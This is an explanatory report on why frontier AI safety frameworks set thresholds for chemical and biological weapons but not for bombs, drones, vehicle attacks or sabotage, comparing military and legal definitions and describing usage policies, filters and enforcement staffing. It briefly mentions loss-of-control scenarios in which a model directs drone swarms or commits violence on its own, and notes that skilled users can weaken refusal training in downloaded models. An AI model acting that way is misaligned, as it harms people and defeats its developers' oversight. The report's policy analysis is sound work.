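# Explosives, Drones, Vehicle Attacks and Sabotage in Frontier AI Risk Frameworks

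## What CBRN, CBRNE and frontier AI frameworks are

Frontier AI frameworks are policies in which developers of the most capable AI models state which extreme dangers they test for and what they will do if a model poses one. Most frameworks cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which governments group together as CBRN. Few cover bombs, armed drones, vehicle attacks or physical sabotage. As a result, a chatbot's help with a small chemical attack can fall under a formal danger threshold, backed by tests before release and extra safeguards, while its help with a truck bomb that would kill more people usually falls under no threshold.

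A developer whose framework leaves out explosives can still forbid help with bombs in its terms of use, train the model to refuse, and close the accounts of people who ask. But there is usually no stated level of bomb-related capability that obliges the developer to act before it releases a model. Part of the background is the label CBRN, which is older than chatbots. For decades, some US institutions have included explosives in the group, others have left them out, and the military has done both.

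### The terms

The four CBRN categories classify weapons by what causes the harm. A nerve agent is a chemical weapon, and anthrax spores are a biological one. A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, while a nuclear weapon releases its energy in a nuclear explosion. The categories do not depend on scale, so a person who fills a single room with toxic gas and an army that gasses a town have both carried out chemical attacks.

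CBRNE adds a fifth class, high-yield explosives. The standard example is a large truck bomb. "High-yield" describes an explosive's effect rather than its material. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and High-Yield Explosives Consequence Management* (2006), a military doctrine manual, covers explosives that could cause mass casualties and large-scale destruction. A letter bomb meant for one person would not fit that description.

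In this report, a conventional attack is one that uses explosives, a vehicle, armed drones or physical sabotage. Examples include driving a van into a crowd and wrecking an electricity substation. Firearms appear only for comparison.

Four more terms belong to the AI companies' side of the subject:

- A **threshold** is a stated level of model capability or risk that triggers safeguards, or limits on development or release. A developer might decide, for instance, that it will not release a model able to give serious help with a biological weapon to a person with basic scientific training until stronger protections are in place.
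- An **owner** is a named person or team that must assess a danger before release and can delay the release. A biosecurity team whose approval the company needs before launch is an owner. A moderation team that bans abusive users after launch is not, however good it is at its job.
- **Uplift** is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from using an AI model.
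- **Marginal risk** is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines and printed manuals, already allow.

People often confuse uplift with marginal risk. In an invented example, would-be attackers succeed in 10 of 100 attempts without outside help, 18 with a search engine and a library, and 20 with a chatbot as well. Together, the tools give an uplift of ten percentage points over no help, but the chatbot's marginal contribution is two. A company and its critic could each cite a different one of these figures and both be right, so any claim about uplift needs a stated comparison group.

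The size of the attack matters too. Two extra successes per 100 attempts add an average of one death per attempt if each successful attack kills 50 people. One extra success per 1,000 attempts adds the same average if each one kills 1,000. Arguments over which dangers deserve a threshold depend on both the change in probability and the number of people at risk.

An outcome is "net new" if nobody could achieve it at that scale, cost or skill level without the AI. Companies use this as one criterion when choosing their thresholds. A truck bomb is not in itself net new, because people built them long before chatbots existed. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developer cannot recall it or enforce safeguards on the copies, so a danger the developer misses before release is much harder to deal with later.

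### How explosives entered and left the military grouping

In the second half of the 1990s, the American armed forces began building specialist units to respond to such attacks. The Marine Corps formed its Chemical-Biological Incident Response Force, named for two of the five classes of weapon, in 1996. The Pentagon set up Joint Task Force–Civil Support in 1999 to plan military help for civilian agencies after an attack at home, and by 2006 the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined its job as covering all five classes, including high-yield explosives. In October 2004 the Army activated a headquarters at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, now the 20th CBRNE Command, which brought chemical specialists and bomb-disposal units under one commander.

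There were practical reasons to group explosives with CBRN hazards. Under the 2006 doctrine, the military might have to step in once an incident had overwhelmed or exhausted civilian resources, and a very large bomb can do that just as a gas release can. The commander's list of likely injuries included asphyxiation, radiation injuries, burns, shock and blast wounds. Much of the work in the first hours (assessing the scene, moving troops and equipment, treating large numbers of casualties) is similar whatever the cause. The same manual's glossary also had a broad definition of weapons of mass destruction, which could be "high explosives or nuclear, biological, chemical, and radiological weapons".

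The next revision, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Consequence Management* (2012), dropped explosives from its title. According to its summary of changes, it offers no doctrine for explosives incidents "because of the lack of a residual hazard".

A residual hazard is one that persists after the event. Nerve agent can linger on clothing and surfaces, infected people can spread disease, and radioactive dust keeps emitting radiation. Responders then have to mark out contaminated zones, wash down casualties before hospitals can take them, and dispose of contaminated waste. After a bombing, they face rubble and possibly fire or a second device, but usually not this kind of contamination. A manual largely about prolonged work in contaminated areas therefore had little guidance specific to bombings.

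This is a sensible reason for a manual on responding to attacks, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff were deciding which emergencies need a particular kind of response. The reason doesn't depend on how many people a bomb kills, how easy one is to build, or how likely anyone is to try, and the Joint Chiefs didn't claim that it does.

The revision also changed individual definitions. In 2006, "foreign consequence management" meant American help to another country after a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or high-yield explosives attack or event. The 2012 definition left out explosives. The editors also removed the terms "CBRNE consequence management", "blast effect", "blast wave" and "conventional weapon" from the Defense Department's dictionary.

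In 2012 the US military dropped the E, for explosives, from the title and scope of one series of manuals, but kept it elsewhere. The 2012 glossary still defines Joint Task Force–Civil Support by its role in CBRNE incidents, a few pages after deleting the term for managing them. The National Guard's response teams also kept explosives in their name. Four years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Response* (2016) changed the title again and left explosives out of its scope. But its list of units that might go abroad includes the Army's 20th Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, Explosives Command, which kept bomb-disposal and chemical troops in one organisation.

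The 2016 edition also specifies which rules cover some of the excluded cases. Disasters abroad that involve no CBRN materials, whether natural or man-made, come under foreign disaster relief, which has its own directive, so a commander can look up the rules for a large bombing overseas. It is a separate question whether AI companies specify as clearly what covers the dangers their thresholds leave out.

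The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a CBRN incident to include a release of toxic industrial materials into the environment that creates a CBRN hazard. A conventional explosive that ruptures a tank of toxic chemicals could therefore cause a CBRN incident. This definition suits military planners, because they are concerned with the toxic cloud, whatever device released it. But a company testing an AI model before release has to decide in advance whether help with such an attack counts as help with a chemical attack, because the term "CBRN" alone doesn't make this clear.

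### An ordinary bomb as a weapon of mass destruction

United States criminal law, by contrast, counts explosive weapons as weapons of mass destruction. The federal offence of using a weapon of mass destruction, section 2332a of title 18, dates from 1994. The definition in that year's U.S. Code began with any "destructive device", ahead of poison gas. Congress has since amended the section, but the U.S. Code (2020) still lists destructive devices first, now followed by weapons that use toxic chemicals, biological agents or toxins, or dangerous levels of radiation.

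"Destructive device" is a term from firearms law. Franklin (2019), in *The Interagency's "WMD" Terminology Problem*, lists what it covers: explosive, incendiary or poison-gas bombs, grenades, rockets, missiles, mines and similar devices, most guns with a bore of more than half an inch, and combinations of parts that can make up such a device. There is no minimum number of victims, so a single grenade legally counts as a weapon of mass destruction. The FBI was legally correct to use the phrase for a homemade bomb in its criminal complaint over the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013.

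This broad definition helps prosecutors because they need not prove that a bomb could have killed hundreds of people. Whether it would have left contamination also makes little difference to the charge or the sentence. Under the U.S. Code, it is an offence to use such a weapon, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to use one. The sentence can be any term of years or life, or the death penalty if someone dies.

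This list of destructive devices does not include a van driven into a crowd or an unarmed drone, though a drone carrying a bomb is covered because of the bomb. Even the broadest American definition therefore covers only some of what this report counts as conventional attacks. Adding the E in CBRNE to an AI framework would similarly cover truck bombs but not attacks that use the truck itself as the weapon.

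Franklin, an Army National Guard officer who studied weapons of mass destruction at the National Defense University, compares the legal definition with the one in the Defense Department's dictionary. By 2019 the dictionary limited the term to CBRN weapons that could cause large-scale destruction or mass casualties. It no longer included high explosives, which the 2006 glossary had. A homemade bomb could therefore be a weapon of mass destruction under federal law but not under the Defense Department's definition.

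Franklin complains that officials treat WMD, CBRN and CBRNE as near-synonyms. He warns that agencies using one word for different things may coordinate badly, and that politicians, emergency workers and the public may believe the country has defences it lacks. His complaint largely applies to AI too. If a company truthfully says it tests for CBRN risks, a reader who knows "weapon of mass destruction" from news reports of bombing trials may assume the tests cover bombs.

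These definitions serve different purposes, and none is the only correct one. Prosecutors want a wide offence with heavy penalties, while a decontamination manual has to cover what will still be dangerous the next day. An AI developer needs to decide which kinds of help from a model would be bad enough to delay a release. Neither the criminal code nor the military manuals were written to answer that question, so a definition borrowed from either includes choices made for other reasons.

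### CBRN without the E in AI frameworks

The first frontier AI frameworks appeared in late 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Both used CBRN rather than CBRNE, and neither company is known to have published a reason for leaving out explosives. The Joint Chiefs' reasoning about residual hazards was more than ten years old by then, but nothing on record connects it with the companies' choice.

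Some specialists who write about AI use the longer list. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an opinion article for *Time*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) write that AI companies have committed to reducing risks across the whole range, including explosives. They refer to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. However, they quote no clause that mentions explosives, and their description fits poorly with frameworks that name only four of the five classes.

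More usefully, Hersman and Nelson write that some companies publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic but give no such detail on chemical attacks or improvised explosives. They argue that a pandemic test cannot replace the others because the technical steps are different, so a model that is poor at helping with a virus might still be good at helping with a nerve agent or a bomb. The article names no companies and does not count published tests, so it does not show how common the omission is. If they are right, the puzzle of the small chemical attack and the truck bomb needs a qualification. Although the chemical attack has a threshold on paper, outsiders may still have little evidence of how a given model compares with it.

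## The criteria that decide which dangers get a threshold

Chemical weapons have a written threshold because they met the criteria for selecting dangers. OpenAI and Meta have each published their criteria, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a similar list based on its members' practice. All three organizations consider whether AI makes possible something that was out of reach before and whether the harm would be very large. It is hard to show that a truck bomb meets either criterion. How hard depends on what counts as one harm and what counts as new, and the companies leave room for more than one answer.

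### From candidate to category

The first step is to propose a danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which covers practice at Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two ways to do this. Analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon or a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help cause it. They can also start with what models can do and ask what harm could follow.

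A team that starts from model capabilities may be more likely to consider a truck bomb than one that starts from catastrophes such as pandemics and market crashes, because a model that is good at chemistry or planning could help with many kinds of attack. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, also lists serious incidents, near misses and user feedback among the things that can alert the company to a new risk. A real bombing planned with a chatbot could therefore bring explosives to the attention of the people who maintain the list.

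The next step is threat modelling, in which experts write out the chain of events between a model's help and the final harm. The company then holds the result against its criteria. At OpenAI this can end in one of three ways:

- The danger becomes a "Tracked Category". OpenAI tests for it before each major release and sets capability levels called High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too.
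- It becomes a "Research Category". OpenAI works on threat models and tests for the danger, but sets no High or Critical level for it.
- It gets neither, and stays with the company's ordinary safety work, such as usage policies and refusal training.

Meta similarly sets thresholds for some "catastrophic outcomes", studies other dangers as "emerging", and leaves the rest to safety processes outside the framework.

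A threshold also makes specific people responsible for reviewing a danger. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level, and either can demand more testing or safeguards before approving a release. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Neither process requires anyone to sign off on how well a model can help with a bomb unless bombs are on the company's list of dangers with thresholds.

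### What the published lists ask

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of that document, has five criteria. A danger must meet all of them to become a Tracked Category:

1. **Plausible.** There is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** A plausible scenario leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
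4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI, "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI added the number of victims fairly recently. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in 2023, required the same economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals", which might have included a large bombing. The 2025 version excludes such a bombing unless it has thousands of victims.

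OpenAI acknowledges that an earlier version of Meta's framework influenced its own criteria, and some of the wording is almost identical. Meta's list is one criterion shorter because it has no separate test for measurability, but a danger counts as plausible only if the company can define a scenario that it can simulate. The effects must be "catastrophic", meaning large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, but Meta gives no number of deaths. To decide whether a danger is "net new", Meta compares the outcome with what people can currently do without general-purpose AI.

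The Frontier Model Forum lists four features of risks for which frameworks are "especially valuable": heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. This wording is looser than a strict test that each risk must pass. A risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. The Forum notes that developers share no standard figure for severity, though it mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, it cites the UK's National Risk Register, which calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

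OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of a baseline. Today's chatbots weren't available then, so a company using that baseline compares its model with search engines, books and other older tools. If it compared each new model with rival models instead, it could always argue that one of them was already nearly as helpful. By that measure, no single model would add much, even if chatbots together had made an attack far easier.

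OpenAI's criteria may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI is not known to have published the replacement. It was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, describes safety cases and stricter controls on training, which concern how the company handles models rather than which dangers it tracks.

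### The dangers now on the lists

Google describes how it finds risks but publishes no pass-or-fail list like OpenAI's. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names the areas where the company's early research suggests that significant or severe harm is most likely, and Google says it will keep looking for others. OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal duties in California and the European Union.

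| Company and version | Dangers covered | Explosives, drones or physical sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement. Research only: nuclear and radiological weapons, plus four kinds of risky model behaviour | Not among the categories |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Not among the categories |
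| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | None |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; cybersecurity, including scams; loss of control. Emerging: radiological and nuclear weapons, physical autonomy | Drone swarms and damage to infrastructure, as an emerging outcome with no threshold. No explosives |
| Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, as surveyed by the Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 | At least two of CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour | Not among the areas of consensus |

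The survey predates the three 2026 documents in the table and gives only the areas that the Forum's members have in common, so a company could cover other areas as well. It also doesn't include xAI among the Forum members whose frameworks it lists.

Meta comes closest to covering a conventional attack. Its emerging outcome, "physical autonomy", includes an AI system that directs a swarm of commercial drones to kill people or destroy infrastructure much more easily than human operators could. In the sample scenario, the machines act without meaningful human supervision once a person starts them. The scenario would not cover a person who asks a chatbot for advice and then flies one drone by hand.

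OpenAI's governance framework similarly includes in loss of control a model acting on its own in a way that would be murder or assault if a human did it. That would cover a model that decided to blow up a building, but not one that coached a human bomber. The framework's CBRN category wouldn't cover the coaching either if the explosives were ordinary.

### A truck bomb, criterion by criterion

The table applies OpenAI's five criteria, which include Meta's four, to a hypothetical truck bombing. A person with no training in explosives plans the attack with a chatbot's help and kills about 170 people, roughly the toll of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

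| Criterion | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass | A model could give help that matters, and truck bombs have killed on this scale |
| Measurable | Probably pass | Explosives specialists could grade a model's answers, as biologists do for biological weapons |
| Severe | Fail at OpenAI, unclear at Meta | The toll is far below "thousands", but Meta gives no number |
| Net new | Fail, if the method is what counts | People built and used truck bombs without AI |
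| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass | The deaths are immediate and nobody can reverse them |

It is slightly generous to say the bomb passes the plausibility test, because OpenAI asks for a path to *severe* harm, and on a strict reading a danger that is too small also fails. The bomb would fail only because of the scale of harm, since the scenario requires very little speculation compared with a novel pathogen.

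The truck bomb clearly fails the severity criterion. OpenAI counts grave injuries as well as deaths, which brings the bomb a little closer to the threshold, since a large explosion injures more people than it kills. But if "thousands" means at least 2,000, the bomb would still have to gravely injure 1,830 people in addition to those it killed. The damage to a building and its surroundings also falls far short of the economic threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

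A truck bomb doesn't qualify for a Research Category either, for the same reason. OpenAI reserves these categories for capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all the criteria. Nuclear weapons are included because their potential harm is enormous, but much of the necessary knowledge is classified and fissile material is hard to get. A truck bomb is easier to study and can do much less harm. It therefore falls into no category under the Preparedness Framework.

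OpenAI's other document, its governance framework, has a much lower bar. It counts the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. The truck bomb's death toll exceeds that by about 120. Such an attack still gets no threshold, because the document has risk categories only for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI sets out no levels of bomb-related capability and no tests for them.

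The governance framework's bar is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it reflects the company's own practices, while the governance framework follows the law. In announcing the governance framework, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Truck bombs can kill enough people to meet the governance framework's bar, but OpenAI's choice of categories excludes them, so their death toll alone doesn't explain why they lack a threshold.

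### Counting by the year, or by the attacker

OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't say that the harm must come from a single event or occur within a set time. Twelve truck bombs of this size in a year would kill 2,040 people, which would reach "thousands". However, only the attacks that AI made possible should count. If ten of the twelve would have happened anyway, AI would account for two attacks and 340 deaths, which is still short of "thousands".

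Counting deaths per year would also change which attacks deserve attention. Two hundred extra attacks that kill ten people each would kill as many people as about twelve truck bombs. A company that counted this way would have to give small, frequent attacks at least as much attention as rare, spectacular ones, and would need to estimate how many people attempt them.

OpenAI already seems to consider frequency in the areas it tracks. It associates the High level for biological and chemical weapons with a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terror events using known threats. For cybersecurity, it worries about a greater volume of existing kinds of attack. A reader could reasonably apply the same reasoning to explosives. This reasoning is harder to apply under the governance framework, because its numerical bar refers to one incident.

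Yearly counting could get the truck bomb past the severity test, but the bomb would still fail "net new" if the *method* has to be new. The wording also allows an outcome to count as net new if "that threat actor" could not have achieved it before. On that reading, a truck bomb would qualify if the person who built it could not have done so with the tools of 2021.

It is hard to decide how narrowly to define the attacker. If the attacker is one particular person, almost any successful help counts as net new, including help with a fairly simple weapon. If the attacker is a whole class, such as small groups without state backing, a truck bomb again fails the net new test, because such groups have built truck bombs for decades. The most useful definition is probably an intermediate one, covering people with a given level of training and money, whose success rate could be measured with and without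 the model. Under that definition, whether help is net new depends on evidence about how much chatbots help, so the criteria alone can't settle the question.

For chemical and biological weapons, the companies do consider the attacker's skill. OpenAI's High level concerns "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who gain the ability to create *known* threats. The Frontier Model Forum's similar example of heightened marginal risk is low-skilled people becoming able to build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before. Yet a non-state group, the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo, had made and used such a weapon long before 2021, when it released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The method of a sarin attack is no more net new than that of a truck bomb, but the sarin attack qualifies for a threshold because the companies consider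 who could carry it out.

Truck bombs could become a Tracked Category at OpenAI only if its criteria were interpreted to add up deaths over time and to consider the attacker's skill, and if there were evidence that chatbots cause enough additional attacks. Meta sets no numerical threshold for severity, so an interpretation based on skill might be enough there.

### Medium-impact weapons and scams

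The outcomes Meta already counts as "catastrophic" help show whether the term could include 170 deaths. One is the spread of known "medium-impact" biological or chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. One scenario involves small cells that learn to increase the impact of otherwise low-impact attacks. Meta doesn't define medium impact, so outsiders can't tell whether it means 20 deaths or 2,000, but the term can hardly require a pandemic.

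Meta's entry on known medium-impact weapons spreading to people of low or moderate skill would still make sense if "explosive device" replaced "biological or chemical weapon". That outcome would pass the plausibility test and cause immediate harm. Meta could still exclude it with evidence that such people can already make or obtain bombs without AI, but the company is not known to have published such evidence.

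Scams fit the list less easily. Meta includes fraud and extortion that cause large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss to individuals or organizations". Each fraud may ruin one victim, so the harm becomes large only when many cases are added together, just as truck bombings would have to be added up over a year. The frauds in Meta's scenario also rely on grooming, in which a criminal builds a victim's trust over time, which fits poorly with the criterion that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta acknowledges that some serious harms unfold gradually or are partly remediable, and says it handles these outside the framework.

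Meta's scenario describes AI running tens of thousands of convincing accounts across several platforms and moving the stolen money with little human help. That would be a new kind of operation, even though fraud is ancient. A chatbot that explains something to a bomber doesn't multiply attacks in the same way, since each attack still needs a person, a vehicle and materials. This difference justifies treating automated fraud as net new, but it doesn't explain why losses spread over many victims can qualify as catastrophic when deaths spread over many bombings are not on the list.

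Google made a comparable choice more openly in April 2026, when it added a lower tier, the "Tracked Capability Level", below its main thresholds. For CBRN, this level covers models that create a material risk of attacks with "significant but not severe" harm by helping people with low to medium resources. A chemical attack therefore no longer has to be a mass catastrophe for a threshold to apply. Google has no corresponding level for a bombing that kills the same number of people. This is the clearest case of the mismatch between a small chemical attack and a truck bomb, and differences in scale can't explain it.

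Some of the mismatch comes from naming dangers by how they are caused. Most of the outcomes Meta lists already specify a path, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, although Meta says that it begins with outcomes it must prevent and then looks for the paths that lead to them. Its cybersecurity thresholds would cover a hacker who blacked out a region and caused large-scale casualties, but not somebody who caused the same blackout by physically wrecking equipment. A list that began with outcomes would have an entry such as "an attack kills more than a given number of people", which would include bombings.

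Meta recently changed its main test for a dangerous model. In the first version of its framework, the test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. In the second, it is mainly whether the model would "substantially contribute", meaning that it is a material factor. A model can now trigger safeguards for a listed danger without being essential to the attack. But a danger is still listed only if the outcome is currently impossible, at that scale or cost or for that attacker, without general-purpose AI. A model's help with the truck bomb may meet the new test, but the truck bomb may never have met the stricter test for listing, in which case Meta has no reason under the framework to check.

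OpenAI covered persuasion in its 2023 framework but removed it in 2025, writing that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions at the level of society. A year later, "harmful manipulation" appeared as a category in the governance framework, although OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it. Conventional attacks that fail OpenAI's criteria could also be added later, because outside rules can require a company to cover a danger that its own criteria exclude.

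### The case for a short list

The best argument for leaving out truck bombs is that a biological attack could kill far more people. OpenAI estimates that millions could die if the ability to create certain novel biological threats spread. An event that killed a million people would kill as many as roughly 5,900 bombings with 170 deaths each. If a model added a one-in-5,900 chance of such an event each year, it would add as many expected deaths as one extra truck bomb a year. A company can't measure a probability that small with any confidence, so it has some reason to be cautious about biology even when an attack seems very unlikely.

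A bomb also does its damage in one place and then stops, and a second bomb requires a second effort. An infectious disease can spread from the first victims to people the attacker never came near. Deaths are irreversible in both cases, but only the disease's toll keeps growing while the authorities work out what happened. In discussing its own safeguards, Google says that defences against some CBRN threats are difficult to build, so the theft or leak of a capable model could do great damage.

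Maintaining a threshold also takes a lot of attention, because somebody has to write the threat model, build tests, run them on new models and check that the safeguards work. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work covers many harms below the bar. If every serious crime had a threshold, the people responsible for stopping a pandemic could spend much of their time on lesser dangers. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar case for separate tiers, with exceptional measures only for potentially catastrophic risks.

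These arguments are strong for contagious pathogens and weaker for some other entries on the lists. Chemical agents don't spread from person to person, and a medium-impact one has a limited toll by definition. Scams kill few people directly. Defending these entries requires an argument based on something other than the worst case.

One possible defence of including chemical weapons but not explosives is that chemical weapons take little extra work to add once a company has a programme for biological ones. Both chemical and biological weapons require scientific expertise, and a model that can guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work might help with either. OpenAI uses its biological tests as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, because it considers the biological threat potentially more severe. Explosives would need their own specialists and tests, so adding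 them would take more of the attention that the short list is meant to protect. But this defence depends on biological tests reliably indicating whether a model could help with chemical weapons, and Hersman and Nelson argue that they can't, because the technical steps differ. If they are right, a company that wants a meaningful chemical threshold will need separate tests anyway, and the extra work becomes a weaker reason for treating explosives differently.

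## Who handles conventional attack risks without a threshold

When a risk doesn't meet the selection criteria, a developer's ordinary safety staff handle it. For truck bombs, the measures are usage policy rules, refusal training, filters that block some answers, analysts who investigate suspicious accounts and sometimes calls to the police. These measures can be strict. OpenAI and Anthropic both ban help with bombs, and Anthropic has advertised for explosives specialists on salaries of at least $245,000. But none of these measures require a company to assess how much a model could help a bomber before releasing it.

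### The rules for users

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit customers from using the company's products for "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". These rules cover explosives, but OpenAI's frameworks don't, and the company doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a threshold takes continuing work, while a ban takes only a single line.

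Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed. Users may not design, make, acquire, test or plan to use "explosive or improvised explosive devices, or their precursors or delivery mechanisms", and the same sentence bans chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, preserves an earlier version that listed only "high-yield explosives" with CBRN weapons and covered other explosives under a general weapons ban. Both versions ban small bombs, but the current one groups explosives of any size with CBRN weapons.

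The two policies cover the four kinds of conventional attack as follows:

| Attack | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing | Names explosive and improvised explosive devices | "conventional weapons or CBRNE" |
| Armed drone | Names fitting weapons to drones, vehicles and other unmanned platforms | No separate entry, but the ban on conventional weapons applies |
| Driving into a crowd | No separate entry, but the ban on facilitating "any act of violence" applies | No separate entry, but the ban on "terrorism or violence" applies |
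| Physical sabotage | Names the destruction or disruption of critical infrastructure such as power grids | "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property" |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using their models for any conventional attack, including the van attack that even the broad American definition of a weapon of mass destruction leaves out. The policies therefore cover a wider range of attacks than any of the frameworks. However, Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers, and OpenAI may approve particular national security uses.

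### How companies enforce the rules

A contract will not stop someone who is planning a bombing, so the company has to back the ban with other measures. The earliest is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model before release to turn down requests that break the rules. Its main weakness is that many of these questions have innocent explanations. Chemistry students, quarry engineers and crime novelists all ask about explosives, and the model usually has no information about them beyond what they have typed.

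Automated filters add a second check. These separate programs examine requests and answers and can block them. Anthropic warns users that a block doesn't in itself mean they have broken the policy. People with a legitimate need can apply for looser safeguards in some fields. Anthropic gives two such programmes as examples, for cybersecurity and the life sciences, both fields in which frontier frameworks set thresholds. It mentions no such programme for people who work with explosives.

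Filters also tend to produce mostly false alarms because real attackers are so rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten of a company's ten million users are planning a bombing. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 innocent people, so roughly one flag in 1,100 would be correct. Making the filter less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but the filter would then miss more of the attackers.

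Human analysts have to sort through these flags. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms*, a job advertisement from July 2026, describes the work. The analyst reads real conversations, decides whether a user is doing harmless research or making "a credible attempt at harm", documents the evidence and escalates urgent cases. The analyst also looks for patterns across the platform that a filter checking one answer at a time could miss, and shares on-call duty. Under its usage policy, Anthropic can then warn the user, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close the account.

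Closing an account ends the help, but the person can continue elsewhere. If the plan is serious, the company has to decide whether to tell the police. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy commits the company to report a planned bombing, though both companies can choose to do so. By contrast, Anthropic promises to inform the authorities about child sexual abuse material and about children who may be at imminent risk of abuse. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation.

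OpenAI has described its practice elsewhere. In August 2025 it wrote that it may refer a case to law enforcement if human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. After a person whose account it had already banned committed a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI said in early 2026 that it would loosen its criteria. Requiring an "imminent" threat is a particular problem for bombings because a bomber usually needs time to gather materials and prepare. The most revealing questions may come weeks before anyone could call the danger imminent.

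A company that reported everyone its filter flagged would overwhelm the police with false alarms. In the invented example, the police would receive about 10,000 names, including nine attackers, and would question many innocent people about school projects or short stories. Careful human review makes the list much shorter, but it requires staff who can tell an odd question about chemistry from a dangerous one.

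Most of these measures fail with an open-weight model, because someone running a private copy has no account for the developer to monitor or close. The developer can still forbid misuse in the licence and train the model to refuse. That training stays with the model when people download it, though users with enough skill can weaken it.

### The people Anthropic has hired for

Anthropic's work on conventional attack risks goes further than its published thresholds might suggest. In January 2026 it advertised for a *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), at a salary of $245,000 to $285,000. It wanted a specialist, ideally with a doctorate in chemistry or a related field and at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons, explosives or both. The duties include building threat models, designing tests of what a model can do with explosives and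 chemical weapons, reviewing users' traffic and responding quickly to dangerous queries.

The Jerusalem Post, citing the BBC, reported Anthropic's explanation that the advertised job was in line with others it had created for sensitive subjects. The newspaper also noted a worry that efforts to make models safer could expose them to more weapons information, even if their developers tell them not to use it. A specialist who writes realistic tests about bombs has to handle such material, so Anthropic needs to keep it out of future training data.

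The job also weakens the argument that explosives would need separate specialists, because Anthropic wanted one person to cover both explosives and chemical weapons. Some of the specialists that an explosives threshold would need may therefore already work there. The overlap is limited, because Anthropic was willing to hire someone with experience in only one of the two fields. It also asked for knowledge of explosives in dirty bombs, which already count as CBRN weapons.

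Anthropic then began recruiting staff to cover conventional weapons more generally. Its *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), posted in August, advertises a job to "own our conventional weapons work". The job covers every class of weapon, up to autonomous systems that choose and attack targets without human approval. It includes threat models and evaluations of how Anthropic's models could contribute to weapons development. *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Conventional Weapons* advertises a matching enforcement job, which pays up to $330,000 and also involves developing tests and monitoring workflows.

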